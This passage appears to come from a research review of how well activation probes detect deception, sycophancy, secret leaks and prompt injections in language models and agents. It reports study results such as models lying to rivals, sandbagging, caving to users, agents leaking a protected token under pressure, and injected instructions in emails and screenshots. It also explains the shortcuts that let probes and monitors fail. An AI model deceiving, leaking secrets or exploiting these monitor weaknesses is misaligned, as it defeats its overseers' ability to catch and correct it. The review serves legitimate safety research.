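Lu also computed a correctness direction that gives endorsed and rejected answers equal weight, but this balancing didn't solve the problem. In the other subject, the direction's AUROC for correctness on the conflict cases was only 0.17–0.44. One possible reason is that balancing can remove only the part of a shortcut that the researcher has measured, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record how strongly a model endorses an answer. If endorsed answers that are right get stronger endorsement than endorsed answers that are wrong, the balanced direction still partly reflects the model's verdict.

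The conflict cases come from questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only confident verdicts counted. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a correctness probe would encounter such conflicts in ordinary use. But they suggest that a probe can transfer between subjects and still miss wrong answers that the model would judge correct.

### Forecasting the answer instead of the truth

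Some of the probes that failed to track the truth still predicted the model's answers well. The reward-trained Gemma lied on every rival trial, so its answer was always the opposite of the truth. The last-layer probe with a truth AUROC of 0.006 therefore had an AUROC of 0.994 for the model's answer. At earlier layers, the ally-trained probe ranked the truth perfectly, so its AUROC for the model's answer would have been 0.

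So the middle layers that suit a truth probe can be wrong for an answer probe, but a late layer doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The Llama and Mistral models in the last two rows of the table gave every rival the same value. Their last-layer probes still ranked the trials largely by the true bit, even though that bit had no effect on the answer.

Adding the probes' directions to a model's activations gives some further evidence that the ally-trained probe is linked to the output. Jayabahu did this at layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, on rival trials where the true bit was 1. With the ally-trained direction, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93%, depending on the sign and size of the addition. With the direction trained on both roles, which tracked the truth better, the share ranged only from 37% to 52%.

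An answer probe is trained on the model's own answers, which are the same as the correct answers if the model gets every training question right. The training data therefore have to include questions the model gets wrong, which are harder to collect for more accurate models. Such errors can help separate the two sets of labels, as with an instructed Mistral model in the simpler game. It lied to every rival but also gave allies the wrong value 47% of the time, so its answers on ally trials were almost unrelated to the truth. The truth probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.970 on rival trials, as one would expect if the model's errors had accidentally balanced the training data.

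Ashok and May's answer probes may also have partly learned to detect the correct answer. This would explain why their predictions tended to be wrong on questions that the model often answered incorrectly, although the model's answers to such questions could be harder to predict for other reasons.

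## Do probes for deception and sycophancy survive a change of style, topic or text source?

Training a probe for a behavior requires examples of that behavior. Wrong answers are easy to collect because every model makes mistakes, but models seldom deceive unless someone asks them to. Researchers therefore usually instruct a model to lie, or insert a scripted lie as the model's reply (off-policy text).

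*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) compares four ways of obtaining training responses for eight behaviors. It tests both linear probes and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Probes trained on off-policy data from the domain being tested did better than probes trained on on-policy data from another domain. Probes also transferred better for behaviors that are visible in the text than for those that depend on intent. This is plausible, since a scripted refusal is still a refusal, whereas a model can process a scripted lie without intending to deceive.

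### What the instruction to deceive contributes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a common method for training deception probes. Researchers insert the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply under two different system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation. One prompt instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The researchers then train a logistic regression to predict which prompt came before the statement.

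The activation at the t-th token of the reply is a function of the prompt P and the reply so far:

h_t = f(P, r₁, …, r_t).

The reply is the same in both cases, so the activations can differ only because of P. The probe therefore learns traces of the prompt. Natarajan and colleagues interpret these traces as an intention to deceive, but they could include anything else that changes in the model when the prompt contains "deceptive" instead of "honest".

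To find out which choices matter, the researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on three other deception datasets. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The low figure for facts suggests that the topic of the training statements matters little. But the percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only three layers.

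They then tested the probes, which were trained on off-policy text, on ten datasets of Gemma's own on-policy replies. The datasets include lies under social pressure, deliberate underperformance on capability tests and attempts to convince someone of a falsehood.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on small samples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
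| Best pair for each dataset, chosen with that dataset's labels | 0.797 |

The default probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984 on the convincing game to 0.374 on lies about well-known facts. Using an instruction pair about giving convenient answers under pressure raised the AUROC on those lies to 0.697. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, and even the best instruction pair closed only about a third of the gap between the default probe and these probes.

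The 0.797 is not a fair estimate of transfer, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the pair using the test labels. To check that the choice wasn't luck, they picked the best of 16 pairs on one half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen pair came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. An operator without labels would have to choose a pair from a description of the expected deception. In a test with artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the pair written for a given kind beat the default in 12 cases but was among the top three in only eight. The deceivers in these examples were also following instructions, which makes the test easier than catching a model that deceives on its own.

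In one test, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The default probe mistakenly flags this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions to state the opposite of the facts does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe reacts when the model makes a true statement in a role that calls for a lie.

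### Pirates, poets and larger models

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether deception probes still work when the writing style changes. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the reply, so they classified text the model had already written. In distribution, their AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model size.

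Kumar then added a style to both instructions. For example, the model had to answer either honestly or falsely in the style of a pirate. The probes trained on unstyled replies did much worse.

| Model | No style added | Average over eight styles | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.820 (formal academic) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.865 (Shakespearean) |
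| Gemma 3 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.672 (pirate) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) | 0.544 (pirate) |

From 4B upwards, the probe did worse on larger models. Kumar argues that the probes had learned small differences in style between honest and false replies, and that larger models remove those differences because they follow style instructions more faithfully. This explanation fits poorly with the results of a text baseline that used only word frequencies, which scored between about 0.48 and 0.56 on the unstyled replies. Any difference in style must have been one that word counts miss.

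Kumar added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic replies to the training data and tested the probes on the other four styles. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. If large models mixed up style and deception in their activations, no training data would produce a linear probe that works in new styles, so Kumar concludes that the apparent problem with scale comes entirely from narrow training data.

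The new probes show that the 27B model's activations contain a signal that survives a change of style, but the unrestyled probes also did much better in the second experiment. The first column below gives the average of the earlier results for the same four test styles.

| Model | Unrestyled probe, first experiment | Unrestyled probe, second experiment | Restyled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
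| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

For the 27B model, almost nine tenths of the improvement came without any restyled examples in the probe's training data. Kumar used layer 27 in the first experiment and layer 34 in the second, and attributes the difference in results to that change. The 4B model's probe also improved without restyled examples, from 0.542 to 0.993 on robotic replies, but Kumar mentions no change of layer there. In the second experiment, probes trained without restyled examples were about equally robust for both model sizes, so the collapse isn't inherent to large models. A poor choice of layer may explain more of it than narrow training data does. The restyled examples may also have helped with choosing the layer, since Kumar selected layer 34 while training the probe that used them.

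It is less clear what the restyled probe detects. Kumar's check found the correct answer in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive replies, depending on the model. The original probe separated these failed lies from honest replies as well as it did the successful ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both the 4B and 27B models. It seems to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model carries it out. The check is also crude, and counted a reply that correctly placed the musical *South Pacific* in World War II as a successful lie because it didn't contain the string "WWII".

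The restyled probe may do the same, because the instructions to answer honestly or falsely had the same wording in all eight styles. A probe that learned to detect that wording in four styles could easily detect it in the other four. The questions also came from the same pool throughout, so the 0.98 doesn't measure how well the probe works on new topics or new kinds of deception.

### From one kind of deception to another

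Kumar tested the original probes on two other kinds of deception. In one dataset, the model deceives someone as part of a role, and in the other, its stated answer contradicts its estimated belief. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on instruction | Role-play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| False answers on instruction | Contradicted beliefs | 0.215 | 0.147 |
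| Role-play | False answers on instruction | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | False answers on instruction | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe ranks most pairs backwards, which can happen when a shortcut feature reverses. The role-play probe for the 4B model transferred well to both other datasets, but the one for the 27B model failed on one of them.

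Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for each target dataset. This slightly lowered the average AUROC for the 12B and 27B models, which suggests that the choice of layer didn't cause the failures. However, the 27B model's average in this check was 0.602 before the layer was changed, while the six scores in the table average 0.418. Kumar doesn't explain the difference, so the check may not apply to the failures in the table.

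*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports smaller drops in performance. A probe trained on deceptive replies from a different source had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading and 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the three target datasets, using only the 100 directions in which the activations varied most, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe used the wrong direction to extract it.

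### True and false answers in the same role

In many deception datasets, the system prompt alone gives away the label, which makes good scores hard to trust. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset built to remove this clue. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The same models also answered each question correctly as an ordinary assistant. Both answers are on-policy, but at this stage the prompt still gives away the label, because every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's.

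The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so a probe could no longer succeed by recognizing the prompt. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed. But this change also makes the true answer off-policy, because a model playing a flat-earther would be unlikely to write that the Earth is round. A probe that flags unlikely text would therefore rank the two answers in the wrong order.

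To find out what the probes had learned instead of truth, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another feature:

- Likelihood. The prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- The character's belief. The prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
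- Compliance. The model must add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The compliance result may also explain the Boeing example, in which the truthful reply went against the instructions the model was given.

Part of the disagreement is about what a probe should flag. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false claim can mislead a reader whatever role the model is playing. Someone who wants to detect an intention to deceive might not want the probe to flag every model that says the earth is flat while playing a character who believes it.

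### Different ways of giving in to the user

Ying and colleagues found that truth probes mostly miss sycophantic lies, and that probes trained on one form of sycophancy don't always detect others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two forms. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a user's false claim, then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model first stays neutral, then adopts the user's opinion. The probes read the end of the model's second reply, after the model has given in or held firm.

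| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Half of each | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Half of each | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Transfer was good in Gemma and poor in Llama, although the researchers built both models' datasets in the same way. They balanced conversation length and drew the user's objections from the same ten phrases, which rules out some shortcuts. A probe trained on half of each dataset did at least as well as the specialized probes, so covering both forms required knowing about them in advance but didn't require more training data.

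In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) trained a probe on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, with phrases such as "I believe the answer is B". They then applied it unchanged to other phrases, a new dataset and two other ways of pressuring the model. The scores are averages for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Pressure from the user | Accuracy, familiar datasets | AUROC, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new dataset | AUROC, new dataset |
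|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same phrases | 99.4% | 1.000 | 98.3% | 1.000 |
| Close paraphrases | 99.5% | 1.000 | 99.0% | 1.000 |
| Objection after the model's answer | 50.8% | 0.786 | 50.3% | 0.820 |
| Objection with an argument | 51.8% | 0.752 | 52.0% | 0.800 |

New wording and new questions barely changed the probe's results, but the old threshold was useless for the other kinds of pressure. If half the replies were sycophantic, a probe that gave every reply the same label would also score 50%. The AUROCs show that a different threshold would have worked better, though not nearly as well as on the original task.

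Shapira and colleagues attribute the failure to the new kinds of pressure. But both objections come after the model has answered, while every training example is a single user message, so the extra turns alone may have shifted the scores. The study's other experiments include a third kind of pressure, in which users say which answer they want to hear. This needs only one message, so probe results for it would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers report none.

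The perfect scores also came from candidate answers that Shapira and colleagues inserted into the model's reply, not from answers the model chose. A probe could get a perfect score on these by detecting whether the answer matches the user's suggestion, which is visible in the text. The results therefore don't show that the probe can predict when the model will give in to the user.

### Forecasting a lie that nobody asked for

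The probes of Natarajan, Kumar, Baez, Shapira and their colleagues all detect behavior in a reply that the model has at least partly written. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, also tried to predict behavior before the model began its reply. Luikham gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact and a question about it. In the instructed cases, the system prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous cases, the system prompt only described a situation in which deception would be useful, and another language model then judged whether each reply was deceptive.

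| Training data | Test data | Tokens the probe reads in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | Reply | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | Reply | 0.999 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | Reply | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | Last prompt token | 0.604 |

Only the last row is a forecast, and it was barely better than chance even without a distribution shift. This may be because the model doesn't decide whether to deceive until it is writing, because the outcome depends on random sampling, or because a linear probe misses a signal in the prompt activations. Forecasting instructed deception is easy but not very useful, because you can already read in the prompt whether the model was told to deceive.

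Once the model had written its reply, probes transferred in both directions between instructed and spontaneous deception. The 0.918 score is slightly favorable because it comes from the best-performing combination of token positions. When a probe trained on instructed deception had to distinguish inventions, omissions and honest replies, it correctly labeled only 16% of the spontaneous inventions and 39% of the omissions, but over 99% of the honest replies. Spontaneous deception made better training data. Luikham suggests that its subtler traces, or the noisier labels, may have kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting.

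The activations at the last prompt token still affected the model's behavior. Luikham calculated the average difference in activations between deceptive and honest cases at this token, then subtracted it from the activations while the model wrote. Subtracting the direction from spontaneous cases made 86% of the replies that had contained made-up information honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The number of such replies was small, but a direction can evidently influence deception without predicting it well.

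Deception can also come from training rather than from a prompt. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on models fine-tuned to lie without being told to. The detectors could do substantially worse on these models than on models of similar size that lied because of a prompt. The researchers created the training examples by using a prompt to elicit lies and then removing the prompt, so lying that emerges during ordinary training could differ from both kinds.

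## Do probes that predict an agent's actions work in new scenarios and applications?

Luikham's probes could hardly forecast spontaneous deception before the model began to write. Probes for agents are even harder to train and test. One episode (a single run of an agent on one task) can contain dozens of model calls, and each call could trigger a false alarm. The prompt grows with each call, so the activations can indicate how far the episode has progressed. Much of the prompt comes from tools, which return emails, files and web pages that neither the user nor the developer wrote. The outcome often applies to the whole episode, so if an agent leaks a password at its thirtieth call, the researcher has to decide whether the 29 earlier calls count as positive examples.

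Researchers also disagree about what to label. Suppose an outsider plants an instruction in an email that an agent will read. A probe can be trained to detect whether the agent has just read the instruction (exposure) or to predict whether it will carry it out (action). If the agent reads the instruction but ignores it, the example is labeled positive for exposure and negative for action.

### Which call will give away the secret?

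*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests forecasts of whether an agent will leak a secret. Two language-model agents share a workspace. One has to read a configuration file and write a short status report, and its operator has told it never to share a secret value from a protected file. The other, a colleague, keeps asking for the secret for up to 20 rounds. The six scenarios use secrets such as a deploy token (a password for installing software), a reserve price or a capacity figure. A call counts as a leak if its output contains the exact secret, so nobody has to judge the replies.

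Training a probe requires a model that sometimes leaks the secret and sometimes refuses. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, leaked it in 66 of 152 development episodes. gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, mostly refused direct requests, so its colleague used another kind of request. The model then leaked the secret in 146 of 238 episodes. Neither model leaked the secret when the colleague didn't ask for it. Gemma-4-31B was unusable because it almost never leaked the secret under direct requests and always leaked it in a small batch of episodes with the other kind.

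The main probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last prompt token of each call. Raghav scores the probe only on calls made after the agent has read the secret, up to and including the first leak. If earlier calls counted, a probe could do well just by detecting whether the agent had read the secret.

Leaks also tend to happen in early rounds, so a probe can use the round number as another shortcut. Suppose three of ten calls leak in round 1 and one of ten leaks in round 5. A probe that gives every call in round 1 a score of 0.3 and every call in round 5 a score of 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.66 over all 20 calls, although it can't distinguish between calls in the same round.

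To remove this advantage, Raghav compares each leaking call only with other calls from the same scenario and round. If group g contains n_g leaking calls, the overall score is

AUROC = Σ n_g AUROC_g / Σ n_g.

The probe in the example now scores 0.5. In the real data, Jev, a commercial language model, estimated from the transcript whether the next reply would contain the secret. On gpt-oss-20b, its AUROC was 0.86 over all calls but 0.40 within scenarios and rounds. Jev gave high scores to calls under pressure from the colleague, which doesn't help when every call in the comparison is under the same pressure.

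The matched comparison discards data because it uses only groups that contain both leaking and non-leaking calls. For Qwen, it used only 1,039 of the 2,976 scored development calls, including all 66 leaks.

### A new secret in a familiar task

To test transfer, Raghav trained the probe on five of the six scenarios and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each scenario. The layer was chosen without using the held-out scenario. A separate set of test episodes came from scenarios seen in training. The table gives the AUROC within each scenario and round. The text baseline is trained on the same labels as the probe, but uses word counts from the prompt, with the secret masked.

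| Test | Detector | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenario | Probe, last prompt token | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Held-out scenario | Probe, reasoning tokens | not applicable | 0.93 |
| Held-out scenario | Text baseline | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| New episodes, known scenarios | Probe, last prompt token | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| New episodes, known scenarios | Probe, reasoning tokens | not applicable | 0.91 |
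| New episodes, known scenarios | Text baseline | 0.96 | not reported |

The Qwen probe did not appear to do worse on scenarios held out of its training. When Raghav mixed all six scenarios in training and testing, the AUROC was 0.93, slightly lower than for held-out scenarios. Part of that difference may come from combining the scores of separately trained probes.

The likely reason is that the scenarios are very similar. All six use the same task template, in which the agent reads a configuration file, writes a status report and protects a randomly generated string. The operators' rules are also almost identical in all but the main scenario, except for the name of the secret, the file and what happens after a leak. The 0.96 therefore measures transfer to a new secret within a familiar task. It is weak evidence that probes would work on an agent that handles customer complaints or buys plane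 tickets.

The text baseline also did well on held-out scenarios. On Qwen, the probe beat it by 0.035, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.076. On the test episodes, the difference was about 0.02, and the interval included zero. The prompt therefore contains most of the information that predicts a leak, though a model may need training on labelled leaks to use it. Jev, which had no such training, reached only 0.75 on the test episodes.

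One visible clue is that the agent has just read the protected file. A rule based only on this clue had an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen and 0.80 on gpt-oss-20b. The probes must use more than this clue, because among calls that came right after a read, they had AUROCs of 0.85 on Qwen and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b.

The results for gpt-oss-20b are less certain. Its test episodes contain only 26 leaking calls that count, and the 95% interval for the last-token probe runs from 0.66 to 0.95. Its leaks may also be a different behavior. In nearly all of them, the model copied the secret into a shared file along with other settings, which may reflect carelessness as much as giving in to a colleague.

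### How early the warning comes, and what it costs

Raghav also trained probes to look further ahead. The table shows the AUROC on held-out scenarios.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call leak? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will the agent leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will the agent ever leak in this episode? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

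On gpt-oss-20b, the call before a leak usually read the protected file, and a rule that flagged such reads did about as well as the probe. The long-range forecasts may have been poor partly because the outcome was not yet determined. When Raghav restarted episodes from the same state, they often ended differently, and no probe could have predicted these differences from the shared prompt.

The one-call warning still leaves time to block an output, but false alarms are a problem. The threshold flags 5% of calls in development episodes where the colleague never asks for the secret. On the Qwen test episodes, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%, and flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes without a leak. Only 24% of the flagged calls were leaks.

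The probe's false-alarm rate varied widely even among these similar scenarios. It flagged 1.9% of calls in leak-free episodes about a reserve price and 14.3% in those about an integration code, although its AUROC was nearly the same for both (0.98 and 0.97).

False alarms also accumulate over an episode's calls. The probe raised at least one in 59% of leak-free episodes, which had a median of 23 scored calls. Raghav used the test episodes to choose a threshold that stopped only about one in 20 leak-free episodes, and it caught 10 of the 38 leaking ones. A threshold chosen to stop the same share of leak-free training episodes stopped 29% of the leak-free test episodes.

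The probe also raises alarms when the operator allows the agent to share the secret. Raghav took saved prompts that had led to leaks and changed the rule to permit sharing, but kept the agent's earlier refusals. This changed the probe's score by a median of 0.00 on both models. In new episodes with Qwen, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure that came directly after the agent read the file, whether the rule forbade it (98%) or allowed it (97–100%). Among disclosures that didn't directly follow a read, the probe flagged 61% of forbidden ones. It flagged 33% of permitted ones in episodes where the colleague asked at once.

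The difference between 61% and 33% may reflect the agent's earlier conflict over sharing the secret rather than whether sharing was permitted. Most forbidden leaks followed a refusal or hesitation, while in every permitted episode the agent shared the secret without resistance. An alarm before a permitted disclosure correctly predicts what the agent will do next, but it is a false alarm if the probe is used to enforce a rule.

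### Detecting injected instructions in new applications

Other probes detect whether an agent has been exposed to an indirect prompt injection, which is text that an outsider places in an email, file or web page to make the agent do something its user didn't request. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) study these probes with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. They collected about 23,000 runs from each of six open models.

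The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read injected text (positive cases) with other moments in the same attacked runs (negative cases). The two groups therefore also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. To measure the effect of these differences, Kale and Vishwanath trained a baseline on seven numbers, such as the step number and prompt length, without using the model's activations or the words of the text. The baseline's AUROC was 0.96–0.98 in applications from the training data and 0.91–0.96 in new ones, compared with 0.97–1.00 for the probes.

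Holding out an application did not expose this shortcut because, in every application, AgentDojo inserts its injections at predictable points and usually makes the tool output longer. A leave-one-out test can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut changes in the held-out data.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore built harmless cases that match each attack more closely. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task in a run without an injection, and a look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also inserted harmless instructions addressed to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. To test whether the probes still flagged the request itself, they removed the formatting from real attacks.

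They compared three probes. The standard probe follows an earlier recipe. The second probe uses the same data but a logistic regression with stronger regularization. The matched probe uses this logistic regression and adds clean runs, look-alikes and unformatted attacks to the training data. To test the probes on new applications, they trained them on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two. The table gives medians over the six models, and its last four columns show the share of cases each probe flagged at its default threshold.

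| Applications | Probe | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Unformatted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Standard | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Seen | Logistic regression, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Seen | Logistic regression, matched data | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New | Standard | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
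| New | Logistic regression, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New | Logistic regression, matched data | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In applications seen in training, the matched data helped the probe flag far fewer harmless cases while still catching nearly all the attacks, including unformatted ones. Some of this success may depend on details that AgentDojo reuses, such as a single attacker account in each application.

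The benefit of matched data is less clear in new applications. False alarms fell sharply, but detection of unformatted attacks also fell, from 89% to 58%, and the AUROC against clean twins rose only from 0.91 to 0.92. Much of the drop in false alarms may therefore come from the probe scoring everything lower, and raising the threshold would have had the same effect. For unformatted attacks, the matched data did improve the ranking somewhat, raising the AUROC against clean twins from 0.82 to 0.85.

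Results also varied widely between models, which the medians don't show. With each probe's threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean twins, the matched probe caught 82% of attacks on Gemma-4-31B in new applications, while the standard probe caught 30%. On one Nemotron model, the matched probe caught 54% and the standard probe caught 59%. Training on three applications instead of two barely changed the results.

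Clean twins and look-alikes reduced different kinds of false alarms. In seen applications, adding only twins to the standard data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut false alarms on twins only to 45%, so the matching mattered. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%. But the training look-alikes all had the same format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the matched probe flagged 49% of the notices.

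Which probe did better depended on the applications used to set the threshold. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the matched probe caught a median of 82% of successful attacks in new applications, and the standard probe caught 80%. With a threshold based on normal outputs from the new application, the standard probe caught 87% and the matched probe 74%. The matched training data is therefore most useful to an operator who can't recalibrate the probe.

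A text baseline that used only word counts from the latest tool output separated formatted attacks from clean twins almost perfectly in new applications, probably because AgentDojo uses the same attack formats in every application. With the matched training data, its AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the probe. With its old threshold, however, the baseline caught only 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe. With a threshold from the new application, it caught 87%. The activations were useful here because the probe's threshold transferred better, even though the probe ranked formatted attacks less well.

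### When matching the step is not enough

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, applied matched comparisons to an agent that sees screenshots. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, and 80 recorded browsing tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark. At one step of each task, they injected an instruction as a visible banner, as hidden text in the page's structure or as part of a tool result. The model processed the recorded steps but did not control a live browser.

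For banner attacks, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 when the negatives were all the clean steps in the 20 test tasks, and 0.997 when Li and colleagues compared each attacked step only with the clean version of the same step. The second comparison rules out position in the task as the explanation. But the clean version has no banner, so the probe could succeed by detecting any banner, whatever its text.

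To test this, Li and colleagues put other banners with the same position, size and color on the same screenshots and applied the same probe.

| Harmless banner | AUROC, harmless banner against clean steps | AUROC, attack against harmless banner |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary interface instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

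The probe could not distinguish an injected instruction from a banner of gibberish. It usually ranked the injected instruction above an ordinary one, so it may have learned something about meaning. However, there were only five ordinary instructions, and typography could explain both results because the gibberish kept the punctuation and capital letters of the injected instructions. The comparison with gibberish used only 20 test tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference is possible.

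On AgentDojo, the median AUROC of Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87 against clean twins in seen applications, while Li and colleagues' probe on Mind2Web lost almost nothing. This is probably because the standard AgentDojo training data had no clean runs, whereas the Mind2Web data included clean versions of every step. The Mind2Web probe therefore couldn't rely on position, but it could still rely on the banner's appearance because its training data had no harmless banners.

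For text injections, the probes' AUROCs were lower, at 0.705 in the page structure and 0.771 in tool results. A baseline that used four numbers scored 1.000 on both, but one of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. This difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every text injection, so the perfect score follows from how Li and colleagues built the data and doesn't show that the probes used length. Stronger evidence comes from harmless insertions of roughly similar length, which the probes tended to rank above the attacks, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

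The probes also transferred unevenly between the three places where an injection could appear. A probe trained on the two kinds of text injection, page structure and tool results, had an AUROC of 0.512 on banners, which is close to chance. A probe trained on banners and page structure had an AUROC of 0.752 on tool results, though its training data included one kind of text injection.

### Exposure is not obedience

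An exposure probe that flagged every attack and nothing else would still poorly predict what an agent will do. In the AgentDojo runs with the main attack format, the six agents carried out the injected request only 9–30% of the time, so 70–91% of the probe's alarms would be for requests that the agent didn't carry out.

An AUROC can hide this. Suppose an agent reads injected text at 50 of 100 moments and obeys ten times. A perfect exposure probe gives all 50 attacked moments a score of 1 and all clean moments a score of 0. As a forecast of obedience, it ranks each of the ten positives above 50 negatives and ties with the other 40, so

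AUROC = (50 + ½ · 40) / 90 = 0.78.

Among the attacked moments alone, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Raghav's comparison avoids this problem because the colleague asks for the secret in every episode used, and the score compares calls from the same round. Gao's probe also predicts action rather than detecting exposure.

Scores from an exposure probe may still contain some information about whether the agent obeys an attack. Kale and Vishwanath compared the attacks that their matched probe caught in new applications with those it missed. On Qwen3.5-9B, the agent obeyed 49% of the attacks the probe caught and 8% of those it missed. Three other models showed a similar pattern, while on gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B the rates were similar or equal. This doesn't establish that the probe detects a decision to obey, because differences between applications could explain part of the pattern.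 On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the probe missed 99% of attacks in the office workspace and at most 44% in any other application.

Li and colleagues couldn't test the connection. Their labels record only that an injection was present, and the replay supplied the correct earlier actions at every step, so a wrong action could not affect later steps.

### Will the agent call a tool?

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next step of a task needs a tool, such as a calculator or a database search. They ran GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on recorded multi-step tasks from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset and averaged each model's activations over the last 32 tokens before each step. Their main probes used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.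 They also trained ordinary probes directly on the activations.

They then applied the unchanged probes to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with different tools and prompt formats. The table shows how often the probes agreed with the datasets' labels.

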